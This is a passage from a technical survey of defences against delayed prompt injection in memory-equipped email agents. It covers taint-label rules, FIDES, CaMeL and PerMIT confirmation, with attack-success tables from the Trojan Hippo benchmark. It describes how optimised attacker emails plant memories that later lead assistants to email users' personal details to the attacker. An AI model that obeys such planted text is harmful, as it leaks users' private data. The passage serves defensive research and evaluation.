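An operator can also reserve human review for flagged documents that are about to influence a risky action, such as a payment or an email to a new recipient. Suppose 1% of harmless documents lead to such an action, whether or not the detector flags them, and every malicious one does. A reviewer would then see about 100 false alarms and 99 real ones, instead of over 10,000 alarms. This kind of review would miss an injection that only biases advice. With a delayed injection, the risky action may come weeks after the alarm, so until then the system would have to keep the flag attached to the text and to every memory the agent derived from it.

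## Experiments on limiting what a missed injection can do

A system can limit the damage from an injection it has failed to recognise by recording where each piece of text came from and restricting what the agent may do after reading text from outside. For example, an assistant that has read a stranger's email might be unable to send mail for the rest of the session. An attacker can't get round this rule by rewording the email, because the rule doesn't depend on the email's wording. But the rule also restricts the assistant after every harmless email, and much of the research is about reducing that loss of usefulness.

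In information-flow control, software labels data, for example as "trusted" or "untrusted", and checks the labels before any risky tool call. Provenance labels record where data came from. The check is ordinary program code, like the output filter in Deep and colleagues' tests.

### How a label survives storage in memory

Google's early block on sensitive tools in Gemini expired at the end of a turn, but the attacker's text stayed in the conversation. To stop a delayed injection, a label has to last as long as the text it describes, including while that text is stored in memory. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) gives four rules that achieve this for an email assistant, with each session starting untainted.

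1. A session becomes tainted when the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. It then stays tainted until it ends.
3. Every memory the agent writes permanently takes the label the session has at that moment.
4. While a session is tainted, the software blocks every tool that sends data out.

Suppose the agent reads an attacker's email and saves a note about it ten minutes later. The session is still tainted, so the note is tainted too, even if the agent wrote it in its own words. Three weeks later the user asks about tax, and a memory search returns the note. Retrieving it taints the new session, and the software blocks any email the agent then tries to send.

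The planted note can only have an effect if the agent retrieves it, and retrieving it taints the session. Rule 4 lets the agent send the data only if the session is untainted, so the software must block the email. This proof holds regardless of the wording of the note, the cue or the length of the delay.

Das and colleagues exclude two cases from the guarantee. In one, tainted content gets into memory without its label, which might happen if a user retyped a line from the assistant's summary of an email in a new session. In the other, data leaks through the arguments of a tool that the software doesn't classify as sending data, such as a web search. The rules also don't stop planted text that only biases the assistant's answers.

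### An adaptive attack with a long delay

Das and colleagues tested these rules and three simpler defences against an attack they call Trojan Hippo. Their simulated assistant can read the user's inbox and send, reply to and forward mail. The attacker can only send the user an email, and part of that email enters the assistant's memory when the assistant reads it. After some harmless sessions, the user includes personal details in a question about finance, health, law, tax or identity. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails all those details to the attacker.

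The researchers compared four kinds of memory:

- Context keeps the recent conversation history whole and drops the oldest text when space runs out.
- RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, cuts past conversations into short chunks and retrieves the eight most similar to the user's message.
- Explicit memory is a list of facts that the agent edits with a tool and sees in full at every turn.
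- Mem0 uses a separate language model to extract facts from each turn and reconcile them with those already stored.

An automated search wrote the attack emails. A language model proposed variants, the software ran the agent on each one, and another model scored the results and suggested improvements. The search ran separately for each combination of topic, memory type and defence, so the attack adapted to the defence in place. The researchers then tested the best email with user messages and personal details that the search had not used, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the training examples.

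The table gives the attack success rate after 100 harmless sessions. The first figure in each cell is for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the second for GPT-5-mini.

| Defence | Explicit | Mem0 | RAG | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 15% | 80% / 85% | 85% / 80% | 100% / 60% |
| Store only the user's messages | – | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
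| Limit the length of each memory | 85% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 30% / 15% | – |
| The four label rules | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The attack's success rate reached 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% on GPT-5-mini without a defence, compared with 5% and 0% with no memory. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was already high in the first session after the injection was planted and did not trend downward over the next 100 sessions.

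The individual rates are less certain than the overall pattern. When the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions and repeated the test 20 times, 14 of the runs with context memory reached 100% and the rest were much lower. Das and colleagues say that each rate averages 60 runs, but every rate in the table is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 runs. With only 20 runs, a result of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

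Yang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often in a memory already full of ordinary conversation. However, they counted every later task, whereas Trojan Hippo counts only sessions in which the user raises the subject the attacker chose. The harmless sessions in Trojan Hippo also avoid those subjects, so a search for memories about tax finds little except the planted text.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with emails they had optimised for GPT-5-mini, because a full search against GPT-5 would have cost too much. These emails succeeded 70% of the time with RAG, 35% with context memory, 5% with explicit memory and never with Mem0. Jiang, Bai and colleagues later ran the benchmark on other models in *PerMIT* (2026). No attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, but 80% succeeded on Kimi K2.5 with RAG or context memory. It is unclear whether they repeated the search for each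 model, so the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may have failed because they were tuned to a different model.

### What each defence breaks

Storing only the user's messages keeps the attacker's email out of memory, but 5% to 10% of attacks on Gemini still succeeded. The malicious email may have remained in the inbox for the assistant to read again, which could also explain the 5% success rate with no memory. The defence also leaves the assistant's own suggestions out of memory, so if it recommends a plant for the garden, it has no record of the plant when the user later asks what they decided on. With RAG, the assistant's success rate on such tasks fell from 95% to 25% on Gemini and from 100% to 0% on GPT-5-mini. Das and colleagues did not apply this defence to explicit memory, because an injection could make the assistant call the tool that edits the memory list.

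Another defence stops the agent from saving anything to memory for the rest of a session once it has read the inbox. This held attack success to 5% or less in every setting tested. But if the user mentions an event's budget while going through email, the agent can't recall it the next day. On Gemini, the success rate for tasks that need this kind of recall fell to zero with every type of memory.

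Limiting each memory to 80 characters is meant to separate the attacker's condition from the instruction, so that retrieval returns one without the other. It was the weakest defence because the search for attacks found shorter ones. It made no difference to explicit memory on Gemini, perhaps because the agent sees the whole list at every turn. The limit did preserve most of the assistant's usefulness with RAG.

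The four label rules stopped every attack, but the assistant could no longer answer email. When a user opened a meeting invitation and dictated a one-line reply, the rules blocked the reply every time, even though the user had supplied every word.

One result suggests the software did not enforce the rules everywhere. In one group of tasks, the assistant reads an email and sends a reply that includes a fact from an earlier session. Das and colleagues expected the rules to block these replies, but with all four kinds of memory, the assistant did as well on these tasks as it had without a defence. Either the block failed, or the test gave credit for replies that were blocked.

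Jiang and colleagues found a fault in the benchmark's code that could explain this. When the agent searched the inbox, the search tool marked the session as untrusted in one record, but the tool for sending email checked a different record, which still listed the session as trusted. In their own runs with GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks got past the label rules with explicit memory and 2 of 20 with Mem0, and all four showed this fault. It can't be established from the logs that a planted memory caused the emails, and Jiang and colleagues regard the fault as an error in the code, not a counterexample to the proof. Because a proof covers only software that follows its rules, an operator still needs to test the whole path from the inbox to the outgoing email.

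### Measuring usefulness one task at a time

Benchmarks usually report usefulness as a single average, which can hide complete failure on some kinds of task. Das and colleagues score seven kinds of task separately, according to whether they need memory, the inbox or the ability to send. With RAG and the label rules, Gemini scored 95% on one kind, 100% on four and 0% on two. The simple average is 71%, which could seem acceptable even though the assistant can't reply to email.

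They therefore also report the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

7 / (1/x(1) + 1/x(2) + … + 1/x(7))

The harmonic mean falls to zero as any score approaches zero, because that score's reciprocal grows without limit. The label rules have a harmonic mean of 0%. With the length limit, the seven scores ranged from 70% to 100%, and the two averages were nearly equal, at 89% and 88%.

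The harmonic mean can be too harsh, because a user who never sends email through the assistant loses little under the label rules. Das and colleagues prefer to weight each kind of task by how often people do it, but they found no public data on how people use such assistants, so they tried three made-up usage profiles instead. Saving nothing after reading the inbox worked best for users who mostly ask the assistant to recall things, and storing only the user's messages worked best for those who mostly handle email.

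The drawbacks of the label rules could also grow over time. RAG retrieves eight chunks at every turn. If one stored chunk in ten is tainted and retrieval ignores labels, a turn has a 57% chance of retrieving at least one tainted chunk (1 − 0.9^8). That taints the session, even if the user never opened the inbox. Everything the agent saves afterwards is also tainted, so most of the memory could become tainted over several months.

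### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

An agent can avoid tainting a session if the model that chooses its actions never reads the untrusted text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which stores such text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planner fetches the emails as a variable and passes it to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The summary comes back as another variable, and the planner tells the email tool to send its contents. An instruction hidden in the emails can corrupt the summary, but it can't change the planner's actions.

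In some tasks, the planner's next step depends on the content of the text. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the inbox, the planner must first determine whether there is one. It can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to carry an instruction, and then have that model extract the details into a variable.

FIDES labels data by who may read it and by whether it is trusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read text that combines them. A policy can require that the decision to call a tool came from trusted data and that everyone who will receive the result is allowed to read it.

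Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 of the attacks, and FIDES with its policy checks switched off carried out 21. With the checks on, neither agent carried out any. The policies account for that zero, and the hidden variables let the agent do more work under them, as the share of ordinary tasks completed shows:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
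|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four applications, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same kind of checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without checks. Many of the banking tasks it failed ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids, so Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended. Other failures came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables, and using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

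The security result has two qualifications. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. A company would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. The count of zero successful attacks also depends on the researchers manually rejecting three successes that AgentDojo had counted against FIDES with checks on. Across all the agents they tested, they rejected cases in which the software had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only the wording of some text.

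CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates planning from reading. One model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and a quarantined model processes untrusted text. The software labels each value with its origin and checks a policy before each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is a poor choice for these programs because some of its features make information flow hard to analyse, and recommends a purpose-built language.

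*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than prompt sandwiching, spotlighting and tool filtering (removing tools the task doesn't need), with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. Jiang and colleagues cite a result from AgentDyn, a benchmark of more changeable tasks, where CaMeL completed none. A plan written in advance may not suit a task whose next step depends on what the agent finds, and an automated test may have nobody to answer CaMeL's requests for confirmation.

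AgentDojo tests attacks within a single task, so neither system's results on it cover memory that lasts between sessions. The hidden values in FIDES belong to the current task. To stop a delayed injection, FIDES would have to save each value with its label and hide it again when a later session retrieved it.

### Asking the user to confirm

Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, extend this separation to memory that lasts between sessions. In PerMIT, the planning model receives only references to untrusted memories. When it needs a memory's value, the software displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model approves or rejects the value's use. This display would have prevented Cursor's dialog from leaving most of a stolen message out of view. Jiang and colleagues prove that an untrusted value can reach a sensitive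 tool only with such approval, and a program has checked the central part of the proof.

In the Trojan Hippo tests, no attack succeeded when a language model decided whether to approve each request. When the software approved every request automatically, attacks still succeeded only 0% to 10% of the time on the four main models. Very few attacks depended on the approver rejecting a value, so the language model's perfect result is weak evidence that it could recognise a bad one.

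A model that approves or rejects values is also a detector and makes the same kinds of errors. When each of those four models checked values for its own agent, it rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests. Small separate models rejected 8% to 32%. Jiang and colleagues have not tested an attacker who adapts to the verifier.

People also make mistakes when approving requests. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which users approve prompts without reading them, and of attackers who trick users into saying yes, as SafeBreach did in its test of Gemini. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how long people spend on each request or how carefully they read it.

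They try to reduce fatigue by reusing approvals. Once a user approves a value for a given tool, the agent can use it there again without asking. But a user who approves an attacker's address for one harmless email has also approved it for later ones. Users can also share approvals, so that a memory needs no further confirmation after enough people have accepted it. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing reduced the approvals each user had to give by 38%. The simulation assumed how often reviewers catch a poisoned memory, and the risk rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, which could easily happen if most of them relied on the same model.

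### False values in actions the user requested

Provenance rules help least when the user asks for an action and a planted fact supplies the wrong detail, as in the product deletion that Li and colleagues simulated. The label rules in Trojan Hippo would not stop that deletion, because they block only tools that send data out. FIDES would allow it under a policy that checks who chose the tool but not where its arguments came from. Costa and colleagues say the policies in their AgentDojo tests do not check arguments.

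They reply that a policy can be stricter about some arguments than others. It might require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but let the body include text from the web. For a deletion, such a policy would reject a product number that came from a stranger's email. It would also reject a correct number from the same email, so someone would have to decide which arguments to restrict for each tool.

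PerMIT would show the user the product number and its source before the deletion, which helps if the user knows the right number or distrusts the source. But people ask an assistant to remember such details because they don't know them by heart, and Jiang and colleagues state that a trusted label records who authorised a value, not whether it is correct. A user could check the number against the shop's catalogue, but that means doing by hand the lookup that the assistant was supposed to save them.
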